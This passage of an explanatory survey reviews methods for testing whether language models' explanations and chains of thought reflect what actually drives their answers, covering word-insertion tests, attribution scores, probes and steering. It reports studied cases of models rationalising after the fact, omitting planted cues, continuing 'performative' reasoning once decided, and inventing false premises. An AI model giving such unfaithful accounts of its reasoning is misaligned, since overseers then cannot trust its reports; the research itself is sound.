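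Their observers predicted the labels that small text classifiers gave, such as the profession described in a short biography or the sentiment of a film review. In the full version of the task, the observer studied examples of the classifier's predictions with explanations, then predicted its labels for new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so an observer who ignored it and labelled every text correctly would score 50%.

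Observers given only a task description and the label names scored above 70% on several datasets. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, although they had seen none of its predictions. Adding examples and explanations changed few of their predictions. On one set of film reviews, the observers gave the true label almost every time, whatever the prompt contained. Telling the observers to simulate the classifier generally made them worse at doing so.

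Hiding the label names kept observers from using general knowledge to guess whether a surgeon's biography belonged to "Class_0" or "Class_1", but it also brought back the leak that Hase and colleagues had tried to remove. Poché and colleagues included a dummy explanation that revealed only which profession or sentiment each code stood for. It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it scored higher than every real method of the same type.

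Explanations gave small gains with three of the four observers, so the experiments don't prove that observers ignore them. The gains were clearest for emotions that are hard to tell apart, where general knowledge helps least. All the observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did no extended reasoning. A separate language model wrote the free-text explanations, so they may have contained little information about the classifiers.

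The NSG study is less open to this shortcut, because its models were often wrong about the true outcome and its observers knew the model's answer to a similar case. Explanations clearly changed the observers' predictions there. The shortcut could still account for much of the observers' accuracy without explanations, which was between 64% and 75%. If so, explanations could improve accuracy less, and any improvement would come from cases where the model and the observer disagree. Poché and colleagues recommend oversampling a classifier's errors for this reason. The equivalent for comparing language models is to oversample altered questions on which the model's answer differs from the observer's own.

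### Using the test to compare orders

A model may answer the altered question differently depending on whether it explains before or after answering, so observers should use each explanation to predict answers given in the same order. The experimenter should begin with original questions that received the same answer in both orders, so that observers don't read defences of different answers. These questions will tend to be easier, so the experimenter should report results for the rest separately.

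The observer also needs everything the model had, including any passage, and should have to make a prediction every time. The observer should make each prediction in a new conversation, so that an explanation read earlier can't influence the prediction made without one. It also helps to record the observer's own answer to every altered question. If that answer predicts the model's answer as well as the observer does after reading the explanation, the observer didn't need the explanation.

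The most informative quantity is the advantage of a model's own explanation over one from a different model that gave the same answer, with explanation and answer in the same order. This advantage is small, so measuring it requires a large experiment. The NSG study used 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets and three models per family, and its confidence intervals still extended about a point to either side.

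If only explanation-first texts had an advantage, the most likely reason would be that the text had helped to produce the answer. An advantage for answer-first texts couldn't arise that way, at least for a model with no private trace. The explanation would have to draw on information about how the model decides, either from its internal state at the time or from training.

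## Testing whether the stated reasons match what moves the answer

Simulatability tests an explanation as a whole. An experimenter can also check a single reason by changing one part of the input, seeing whether the answer changes, and looking for that part in the explanation. If adding a word reverses the answer and the explanation never mentions that word, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer. This method tests explanatory faithfulness, so it works whether the model explains before or after answering.

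### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced the counterfactual test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. In one example, a T5 model received a premise about a man in a black suit playing in a symphony and the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit", and labelled the pair neutral. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the label became contradiction, but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour.

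The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and trained a second T5 model to insert words that would change the label. They counted an item as unfaithful if any insertion changed the label but did not appear in the new explanation. They tested the same four arrangements as Hase and colleagues, two of which match the answer-first and explanation-first conditions. The table combines results from both insertion methods. In ComVE, the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense.

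| Dataset | Order | Label changed | Word omitted when label changed | Unfaithful, out of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Answer-first | 63.84% | 48.63% | 31.05% |
| e-SNLI | Explanation-first | 61.15% | 58.27% | 35.63% |
| CoS-E | Answer-first | 56.81% | 85.58% | 48.62% |
| CoS-E | Explanation-first | 67.45% | 87.54% | 59.04% |
| ComVE | Answer-first | 58.10% | 73.84% | 42.90% |
| ComVE | Explanation-first | 62.90% | 77.42% | 48.70% |

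Atanasova and colleagues found no consistent ranking across all four arrangements, but between these two, explaining first did worse on every dataset. On CoS-E, most of the ten-point gap arose because the explanation-first answers were easier to change, as the omission rates differed by only two points. The explanation-first arrangement also used two separately trained models, so order was not the only difference.

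The last column does not measure the share of ordinary explanations that are unfaithful. The researchers tried several insertions per item and needed only one failure, so a longer search would probably have found more. An inserted word might also make the model rely on some other part of the input, in which case an explanation naming that part could be accurate. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but did not test it.

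### Why mentioning everything scores well

An explanation that repeats the whole question always includes the inserted word, so it would pass every time without showing which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore argue that a faithful explanation should mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones.

Suppose an experimenter makes 100 insertions, and 20 of them change the answer. One model writes short explanations and another repeats most of the question:

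| Explanations | Mention the word when it changed the answer | Mention the word when it did not | Counterfactual test score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 60% | 0.50 |
| Long | 19 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 95% | 0.00 |

The long explanations do better on the counterfactual test, but seeing a word in one doesn't tell you whether that word affected the answer.

The basic score in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* counts a failure only when an insertion changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, so insertions that leave the answer unchanged count as passes. If 2% of insertions changed the answer and the explanations mentioned none of them, the score would still be 98%. The paper therefore also measures how often explanations mention the insertion when the answer changes.

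In 2024, Siegel and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no measure of influence with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in the answers' probabilities. For an original question $x$ and a version $x'$ with an added word,

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \bigl|\,p(a \mid x) - p(a \mid x')\,\bigr|$$

In the joyous horses example, the distance is about 0.7. The older test would treat a rise from 49% to 51% as important, because it changes the top answer, and ignore a rise from 1% to 49%. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the explanation for altered question $i$ mentions the added word and 0 otherwise. The correlational counterfactual test (CCT) is then

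$$\mathrm{CCT} = \mathrm{corr}(\mathrm{TVD}_i,\; m_i)$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that mentions have no linear relationship with influence. The table gives scores for three sizes of Llama 2, including scores on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five answer options each.

| Dataset | Order | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Answer-first | 0.245 | 0.227 | 0.411 |
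| e-SNLI | Explanation-first | 0.141 | 0.189 | 0.304 |
| ECQA | Answer-first | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.083 |
| ECQA | Explanation-first | 0.065 | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| ComVE | Answer-first | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.172 |
| ComVE | Explanation-first | 0.125 | 0.201 | 0.238 |

Answering first scored higher at every model size on e-SNLI, but explaining first scored higher at every size on ComVE, so neither order was more faithful in general. The largest model had the highest score in five of the six rows.

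The ECQA scores are all close to zero, yet on the older test, explanations omitted the influential word less often for ECQA than for the other datasets (24.1% of cases for the 70B model when it answered first). Siegel and colleagues suggest that this is because ECQA explanations are long and repeat much of the question.

The measure of influence differs slightly between the two orders. In the answer-first condition, the experimenter compares $p(a \mid x)$ with $p(a \mid x')$. In the explanation-first condition, the model has already written an explanation, so the experimenter compares $p(a \mid x, r)$ with $p(a \mid x', r')$, where $r$ and $r'$ are the model's explanations for the two versions of the question. A small change in the question could lead the model to write a different explanation and greatly shift the answer's probability, even if the average over all possible explanations barely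 changed. Sampling several explanations for each version would make the orders easier to compare.

### Across 75 models

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, extended their 62-model study to 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They also tried the phi-CCT, a simpler correlation that uses only whether the top answer changed. It needs no token probabilities, so it works on closed models. It accounted for 92% of the variance in the original CCT, compared with 9% for the older counterfactual test.

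Larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure. When they answered before explaining, larger Qwen 2.5 models mentioned influential words more often and uninfluential words less often than smaller ones did. An earlier version of the study averages the summary scores for instruction-tuned models over both orders, so those scores show the trend with size but not which order is better.

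Explaining first did change the insertions' effects. Answers that followed an explanation tended to be more confident, so fewer insertions had a middling effect. This matters because the correlation depends on how many insertions change the answer, as well as on what the explanations mention. Let $t$ be the mention rate for words that changed the answer, $f$ the rate for words that did not, and $k$ the number of changed answers divided by the number of unchanged ones. Then

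$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(t-f)}{\sqrt{(tk+f)\,\bigl((1-t)k+1-f\bigr)}}$$

The short explanations in the invented example have $t=0.6$, $f=0.1$ and $k=20/80$, which gives a score of 0.50. If only 2 in 100 insertions changed the answer, the same mention rates would give 0.22. The two orders might therefore score differently because the answers change more easily in one than in the other, even if the mention rates are the same.

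Siegel and colleagues propose a measure without this problem, F-AUROC. They ask a model for explanations of different lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plot $t$ against $f$ for each length. The score is the area under the outer boundary of those points, with 0.5 for explanations that carry no information and 1 for perfect ones. The short explanations above would, on their own, score $(1+0.6-0.1)/2 = 0.75$, however rare the changed answers were. A comparison of orders should also report $t$ and $f$ separately, because a longer explanation usually raises both.

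Individual examples can reveal more than the scores. Qwen2.5-72B was given a premise about an older man sweeping the ground near a building and the hypothesis that he was outdoors. It assigned neutral a probability of 99.8%, with the explanation that he could be sweeping inside. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it assigned entailment 93.8%, with the explanation that sweeping the ground "implies he is outdoors". Both explanations relied on the sweeping, and neither mentioned "greyish", the word that changed the answer.

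A test that matches words can also miss what is wrong with an explanation. In another example, a model was asked which of two sentences violates common sense, one about turning on a television with a video recorder and the other about turning it on with a remote. It correctly chose the video recorder. Adding "unfortunately" to the other sentence switched its answer with a probability of 99.8%, but its explanation still argued that the video recorder was the odd choice. The test records that the explanation doesn't mention "unfortunately", but a reader would notice that it defends the answer the model no longer gives.

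Conversely, an explanation that calls a word irrelevant would still get credit, because it contains the word. The test also misses synonyms and redundant reasons. If the question already contains one sufficient reason for an answer, adding another may leave the probabilities unchanged even if the model uses both.

A positive correlation might also arise because the model guesses well what changed its answer. When Qwen2.5-72B read that a class was "exultantly" enjoying a field trip while their teacher was telling them to be quiet, it mentioned the word in explaining its new answer, but another writer explaining that answer might have mentioned it too. A useful control would be to have a different model explain the same answer, as in the simulatability experiments, and see how much of the correlation remains.

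### Comparing the words behind the answer and the explanation

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) presents CC-SHAP, a measure that compares how much each word of the question contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. It does not involve searching the explanation for particular words.

They estimate the contributions with Shapley values. The method hides different combinations of words and calculates how much each word raises or lowers the probability of the output, averaged over the combinations. Parcalabescu and Frank divide each word's value by the sum of the absolute values, so that the contributions to the answer and the explanation are on the same scale. For an explanation, they also average over all its tokens. If word $j$ contributes $u_j$ to the answer and $v_j$ to the explanation,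 the score is the cosine similarity:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the words contribute to the answer and the explanation in the same proportions, and −1 if the proportions are the same but every sign is flipped. Suppose three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 to the answer, and −0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation. The score is then about 0.20, because the first word contributed most to the answer and the third contributed most to the explanation.

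Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models on 100 questions per task. The table shows their average scores for the five chat models on three of the tasks.

| Task | Answer-first | Explanation-first |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| ComVE | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The answer-first scores are slightly higher, but all the scores are low, and which condition scores higher varies between models. The measure may also put explanation-first text at a disadvantage. When a chain of thought comes before the answer, the model may base its answer mainly on the chain, but the score compares only the words of the question. If those words have little remaining effect on the answer, their proportions could be mostly noise, and a chain that produced the answer could get a low score.

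The measure is also slow, at about four minutes per example, but its results varied little between runs. Other tests gave widely different results on the same material. They passed between 1% and 65% of the explanations from the base version of Llama 2 7B on e-SNLI, depending on the test. For GPT-2, an older and weaker model, the chain-of-thought tests gave exactly 0% or 100% on that dataset, because the model did not react to the edits.

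### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that none of these tests, including their own, measures faithfulness. A faithful explanation has to match the process inside the model, but the tests compare only the model's inputs and outputs. The answer and the explanation could agree even if different internal processes produced them. They call this agreement self-consistency, and argue that it is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

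This is a good objection to treating a high score as proof, but it has less force against a clear failure. When an experimenter adds "greyish" and changes nothing else, the word's effect on the answer can be measured without inspecting the network. Siegel and colleagues ask whether an explanation conveys the factors responsible for a decision, and by that definition an explanation that omits a decisive word is incomplete. Mentioning the word is weaker evidence, because the model could have guessed that it was important.

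Token probabilities do not seem to settle the dispute. Parcalabescu and Frank noted that the CCT, like their own measure, uses these probabilities as well as the output text, but the phi-CCT gives almost the same results without them.

An explanation can probably also be accurate without the agreement that CC-SHAP measures. For example, it might correctly say that the model ignored an applicant's name. The name would then contribute to the explanation but not to the answer, and the score would fall. Longer explanations also need words for grammar and context that had no part in the decision.

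Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*, object to both kinds of test for other reasons. Insertion tests can find only the omissions that the experimenter thought to look for, while attribution measures such as CC-SHAP do not assess what the explanation says. They instead give a model its own explanation, have it write other inputs that the explanation could fit, and check whether it gives those inputs the same answer. If the answers differ, the explanation did not fully determine the answer.

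They found that explanations were insufficient even in this favourable setting, and that larger or better models did no better. This is consistent with the trend Siegel and colleagues found, because a larger model might be better at naming one influential word while still leaving out other conditions its answer depends on. The simulatability gain in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids both problems Nguyen and colleagues raise.

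### Supplying the fact that the model said was missing

In the tests so far, the experimenter picks the change and then checks whether the explanation mentions it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, instead took the change from the explanation. Rastogi had models choose between several options, each with a short profile, then asked which option they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. Rastogi added the missing fact to the profile and asked the original question again in a new conversation. If the absence of that fact had counted against the option, adding it should make the model more likely to choose that option.

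In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later. It answered *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then supplied the missing information by adding a false sentence stating that this director had died in 2010. The model switched its answer to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence.

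Adding any sentence might have caused the switch, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant one of about the same length, adapted from a text about a Chilean football season. The model kept its original choice. To test whether the location mattered, Rastogi added each sentence to a third option that the model had not mentioned. The full experiment had these conditions:

| Added text | Where | What it controls for |
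|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | Whether the model repeats its choice |
| The missing fact | The rejected option | The main test |
| An irrelevant sentence | The rejected option | The effect of adding any text |
| The missing fact | An unmentioned option | Whether the fact attracts the model anywhere |
| The irrelevant sentence | An unmentioned option | Whether the location matters regardless of content |

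Rastogi gave four options to three models, then to three others, and then gave six options to the first three. With nothing added, the models repeated their choice on all 1,264 items.

The main result comes from the first group, where the model switched to the rejected option in 25 items after Rastogi added the missing fact but not after the irrelevant sentence. The reverse happened in 7 items. The odds ratio is $25/7 \approx 3.57$, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.54 to 8.26. The missing fact produced a net gain of only 18 switches, or about 5% of the roughly 380 pairs.

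Rastogi ran twelve such comparisons and used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. The table gives each odds ratio with its corrected p-value in brackets, and p-values below 0.05 count as statistically significant.

| Comparison | First models, four options | Other models, four options | First models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option | 3.57 (0.021) | 1.67 (1.000) | 2.13 (0.149) |
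| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at an unmentioned option | 2.83 (0.243) | 3.25 (0.245) | 4.40 (0.017) |
| Missing fact, at the rejected or unmentioned option | 1.89 (0.243) | 0.83 (1.000) | 2.04 (0.035) |
| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected or unmentioned option | 2.11 (0.349) | 1.22 (1.000) | 4.00 (0.0008) |

Only four comparisons passed. Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to detect an effect of the missing fact at an unmentioned option, and that comparison failed in the first group. It passed with six options, but only because of Mistral 7B. Without that model, the uncorrected p-value was 0.30. The result for the missing fact at different locations also fails without the cases where the model only ranked the rejected option lower and did not say that anything was missing.

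The strongest result was that the same irrelevant sentence was more likely to draw the model to an option if that option was the one it had rejected rather than one it hadn't mentioned. This effect is unrelated to the stated reason. The rejected option was usually the model's second choice, with about twice the initial probability of the unmentioned option, so a smaller change may have been enough to make the model switch to it. That can't explain the 3.57, because both sentences in that comparison were added to the same profile, but it does show why adding the fact without an irrelevant control would be uninformative.

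### An error in reading the answers

Errors in the program that extracted the models' choices nearly changed the conclusions. A typical reply named the chosen option and then explained why another was ruled out. In 17.1% of the replies that could be checked, the program recorded the rejected option as the choice. In the film example, it would have recorded a repeated rejection of *The Hole in the Wall* as a switch to that film.

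With this error, six comparisons would have passed the correction instead of four. Rastogi found the error by checking the program against a separate rule for identifying the choice. The validation found eight defects in all. Five remain in the experiment because fixing them would require new runs.

### How much work the reason did

The models gave these reasons after choosing, but the reasons could still have influenced the choices. The result for the rejected option suggests that a missing fact sometimes did count against an option, and that a later explanation can identify something that influences the model's choices.

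But the evidence for this is weak. The main effect did not clearly recur in the other two groups, although those comparisons were small enough to miss a real effect. The missing fact also read more naturally in its new profile than the irrelevant sentence did, so the model may simply have preferred the option with the more natural or relevant text. Among the third of items where the two were closest in fluency, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 (uncorrected p = 0.099).

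About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact that the model said was missing. Models volunteered such complaints in only 20.8% of items in a pilot, compared with 72.5% when asked. The results therefore describe reasons that models give on request, and the main experiment covers only those that passed a series of checks.

Rastogi concludes that we still don't know whether the stated reason caused the original decision. Even a large, repeatable effect would show only that the fact matters when the model chooses again. The evidence would be stronger if the irrelevant sentence matched the missing fact in fluency and the experiment included options that already contained the fact. Running the same test with the rejection written before the choice would then show whether reasons given in advance predict the model's switches better than reasons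 given afterwards.

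## Checking whether the answer was settled before the explanation began

Neither testing the stated reasons nor swapping the order of explanation and answer shows when a model settled on its answer. If it settled on the answer before it began explaining, the explanation is a rationalisation even when it is written first. High agreement between the two orders can't establish whether this happened.

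Researchers have five ways to check, listed here from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What it requires | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the answer partway through the reasoning | Control over the model's own turn | How early the model can give its final answer |
| Remove the reasoning | The same | Whether the model can give that answer with no reasoning |
| Replace it with reasoning for another answer | The same, plus a way to write the replacement | Whether written reasoning can overturn the answer |
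| Read the answer from internal activations | Open weights and labelled examples | Whether the model's internal state already predicts the answer |
| Change those activations | Open weights and control over each step of generation | Whether that part of the internal state affects the answer |

### Asking for the answer early

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question, cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, and asked for an answer at each cut. They counted how often these early answers matched the answer the model gave after the whole chain.

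Let $m(f)$ be the share of answers that match after a fraction $f$ of the chain. The summary score is the area over the curve (AOC):

$$\mathrm{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(f)\,df$$

Suppose a chain has four sentences, and the early answers match the final answer 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time after zero, one, two and three sentences. The area under the curve is 0.80, so the score is 0.20. A score of zero means the model would have given its final answer at any point, even before the first sentence.

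In a second test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the original model's reasoning, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The original chain correctly reached 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

| Task | AOC, early answers | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
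|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
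| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The full chain changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA but less than 10% on each of the last three tasks. Difficulty alone explains part of this contrast, because a model that is 96% accurate both with and without reasoning must give the same answer on at least 92% of questions. The score also had little relation to how much the reasoning helped. LogiQA had the second-highest score, but reasoning improved accuracy on it by only about one percentage point.

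On every task, mistakes changed more answers than early cuts did. This makes sense because a cut only withholds support for the original answer, while a mistake can support a different one. Some of the difference may be noise, since the model also rewrote the rest of the chain after each mistake. Regenerating the chain from the same sentence without a mistake would measure that noise. The model could also correct the mistake, and the answer would then stay the same even if it depended on the reasoning.

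Lanham and colleagues also extended Wei and colleagues' dot test by using strings of dots as long as the longest chain sampled for each question, and still found no gain in accuracy. Rewording the chains barely changed accuracy, so their wording probably did not contain hidden information that helped the model answer.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, it changed fewer answers when the model was larger or the sums were easier. This fits the expectation that stronger models need written reasoning less, though these models predate today's reasoning models.

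An early answer is also a response to being interrupted and asked for one. If it matches the final answer, we know that the model could already give that answer when asked, but not whether it had chosen the answer before the interruption.

### Differences between kinds of model

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that eight open models gave before and after a chain of thought. Most of the questions tested common sense or analysis, where earlier work had found that reasoning helps little. The table gives averages over models and datasets.

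| Kind of model | Models tested | Answers changed by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, Llama 8B | 25% |
| Trained to reason by reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | 24% |
| Distilled (trained on a stronger model's reasoning) | Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 | 65% |

The distilled models' first answers were also much less certain. A model that can't answer well without a trace will give something close to a guess, which is easily changed. The 65% therefore suggests that these models needed their reasoning, not that they often changed firm answers. The reinforcement-learning models changed their answers about as rarely as the instruction-tuned ones, but more of their changes corrected a mistake.

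Counting changed answers misses reasoning that makes a model more or less confident in the same answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore also tracked the probability of the final answer $a$ after each step of the chain:

$$c_i = p(a \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_i)$$

For instruction-tuned models, this line was mostly flat, except on hard questions such as those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. For distilled models it rose, often sharply at the last step. The researchers take the late rise as a sign that the entire chain was necessary. But the last step often states the answer outright, which alone could produce the rise.

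They also planted cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the model switched to that option. They expected the probability of the cued answer to stay flat when the reasoning didn't mention using the cue, because the cue would already have decided the answer. In two distilled models, however, such reasoning often raised that probability step by step. In those cases it had causal faithfulness, because it affected the answer, but not explanatory faithfulness, because it left out the cue. On GPQA, QwQ-32B's reasoning correctly reported the cue's influence but had little effect on the answer. The model's confidence hardly moved as it reasoned.

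Forecasting gives another example of reasoning that mostly adjusts confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a model's reasoned forecasts with answers it had to give immediately. The two matched on 67% of test questions, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The paper concludes that the model largely chooses its answer before it reasons. This conclusion fits the two thirds of questions where the answers matched better than the third where they differed, though some of those differences may be noise.

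### Removing the reasoning and replacing it

The removal test replaces the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis and asks the model for its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives the usual scoring rule, which counts a chain as faithful only if the answer changes. This rule measures only causal faithfulness, and results in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) suggest that it is too simple even for that.

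They tested five instruction-tuned models, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5, on four yes-or-no tasks:

- Anachronisms: does a sentence contain something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima?
- Logical deduction: does a statement follow from a description, for example of the order of three books on a shelf?
- Social chemistry: is an action, such as keeping things clean, appropriate?
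- Sports understanding: is a sentence about an athlete plausible?

The table gives accuracy without and then with a chain of thought, in per cent.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 73.1 / 77.2 | 87.4 / 87.8 | 77.6 / 67.2 | 78.8 / 78.8 | 75.2 / 87.0 |
| Logic | 62.4 / 62.2 | 65.4 / 89.6 | 64.2 / 67.6 | 72.4 / 83.2 | 78.4 / 88.6 |
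| Social | 78.6 / 81.2 | 89.8 / 88.6 | 85.8 / 85.4 | 88.0 / 86.6 | 87.0 / 86.4 |
| Sports | 67.2 / 76.4 | 77.8 / 89.0 | 66.4 / 74.2 | 69.8 / 81.0 | 79.6 / 87.0 |

For each model and task, Cox and colleagues then took 50 responses with correct answers and altered the reasoning in two ways. They removed it, or they had GPT-5 edit it slightly so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. This table gives the percentage of answers that changed, first for removal and then for the edits.

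| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 4 / 52 | 2 / 70 | 14 / 62 | 10 / 78 | 6 / 78 |
| Logic | 2 / 40 | 20 / 38 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 30 | 10 / 36 |
| Social | 2 / 10 | 0 / 18 | 2 / 12 | 0 / 38 | 0 / 14 |
| Sports | 10 / 28 | 52 / 54 | 32 / 16 | 16 / 38 | 10 / 42 |

On anachronisms, removing the explanation changed at most 14% of the answers, while replacing it changed at least 52%. These results are compatible because the model can still work from the question when the explanation is removed, but a replacement also gives it an argument for the other answer.

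Both can happen at once. Suppose answer A has log-odds of 2 from the question alone, the model's own reasoning adds 1, and opposing reasoning would subtract 4. With its own reasoning, the model gives A a probability of 95%. Without any reasoning, the probability falls to 88%, so the answer stays the same even though the reasoning contributed to it. With the opposing reasoning instead, it falls to 12% and the answer changes.

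Replacing a model's written reasoning therefore shows that the model *can* follow such reasoning, as the driving model did when Lin and colleagues changed its explanations, but not that it needed the reasoning it originally wrote. Cox and colleagues describe the answers as formed before the chain of thought but "held defeasibly", meaning that a contrary argument could still overturn them.

The ellipsis can also distort the removal test. Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its correct answers on sports questions when its reasoning was removed, so it was right on only 48% of those questions, which is about chance. Its overall accuracy with an ordinary answer-only prompt implies that it would have got at least 75% of them right that way. The ellipsis itself seems to have lowered the model's accuracy. If so, the 52% overstates how much the model depended on its reasoning.

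On logic, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy with and without reasoning implies that an answer-only prompt should have changed at least 13% of its correct answers, but replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed none of 50. The prompt with the ellipsis still contained worked examples with full reasoning, which Cox and colleagues suspect made the task easier. This test therefore needs more than one way of removing the reasoning.

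### Reading the answer from internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for each token. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged them over training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

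$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

A new question scores highly if its activations point in a similar direction to $w$. The researchers shuffled which option was labelled A and which B, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the best layer for each model and task, which slightly inflates the weaker probes' scores.

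| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Logic | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |
| Social | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |

A probe that detected only the *correct* answer couldn't explain the anachronism results. It would predict the model's answer only when the model was right, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right only 67.2% of the time with reasoning. Yet the probe predicted the model's answers almost perfectly. Unless most of the errors were unreadable outputs, the activations also predicted the model's mistakes.

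Probes did worst on logic, where reasoning generally helped most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models worked out those answers while writing. But removing the reasoning changed few of them. A model can apparently compute an answer when asked for it, even if a simple probe can't detect it beforehand.

A probe may also fail because it is the wrong kind. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Probes on a single token did little better than chance, but probes that combined activations from all the text so far could predict the final answer, often from the start.

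They compared these probes with early answering and with a monitor, a language model that labelled whether the reasoning so far had reached an answer. On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probes predicted the final answer long before the monitor could. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. On GPQA, the probes and the monitor improved at a similar pace for DeepSeek-R1, but the gap between them was larger for GPT-OSS.

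Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps writing as if it were undecided after becoming confident. Their measure probably exaggerates this, because the monitor's output could be "no answer" while the probe's output was always an answer. Still, the difference between recall and harder questions matches the text-based results.

### Changing the activations

To test whether the direction $w$ affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations $h_t$ at every token the model generated:

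$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". This technique is called steering. Any large change might disrupt a model enough to alter its answer, so they also steered with random vectors of the same size at right angles to $w$. The random vectors changed up to about half of the answers, as we'd expect if a disrupted model guesses between two options. Steering along $w$ changed more answers for every model and task, and the difference was largest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

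The reasoning given with the wrong answers often failed in one of two ways. In *confabulation*, the model invents a false premise that supports the new answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made an implausible sentence seem plausible. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Another model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

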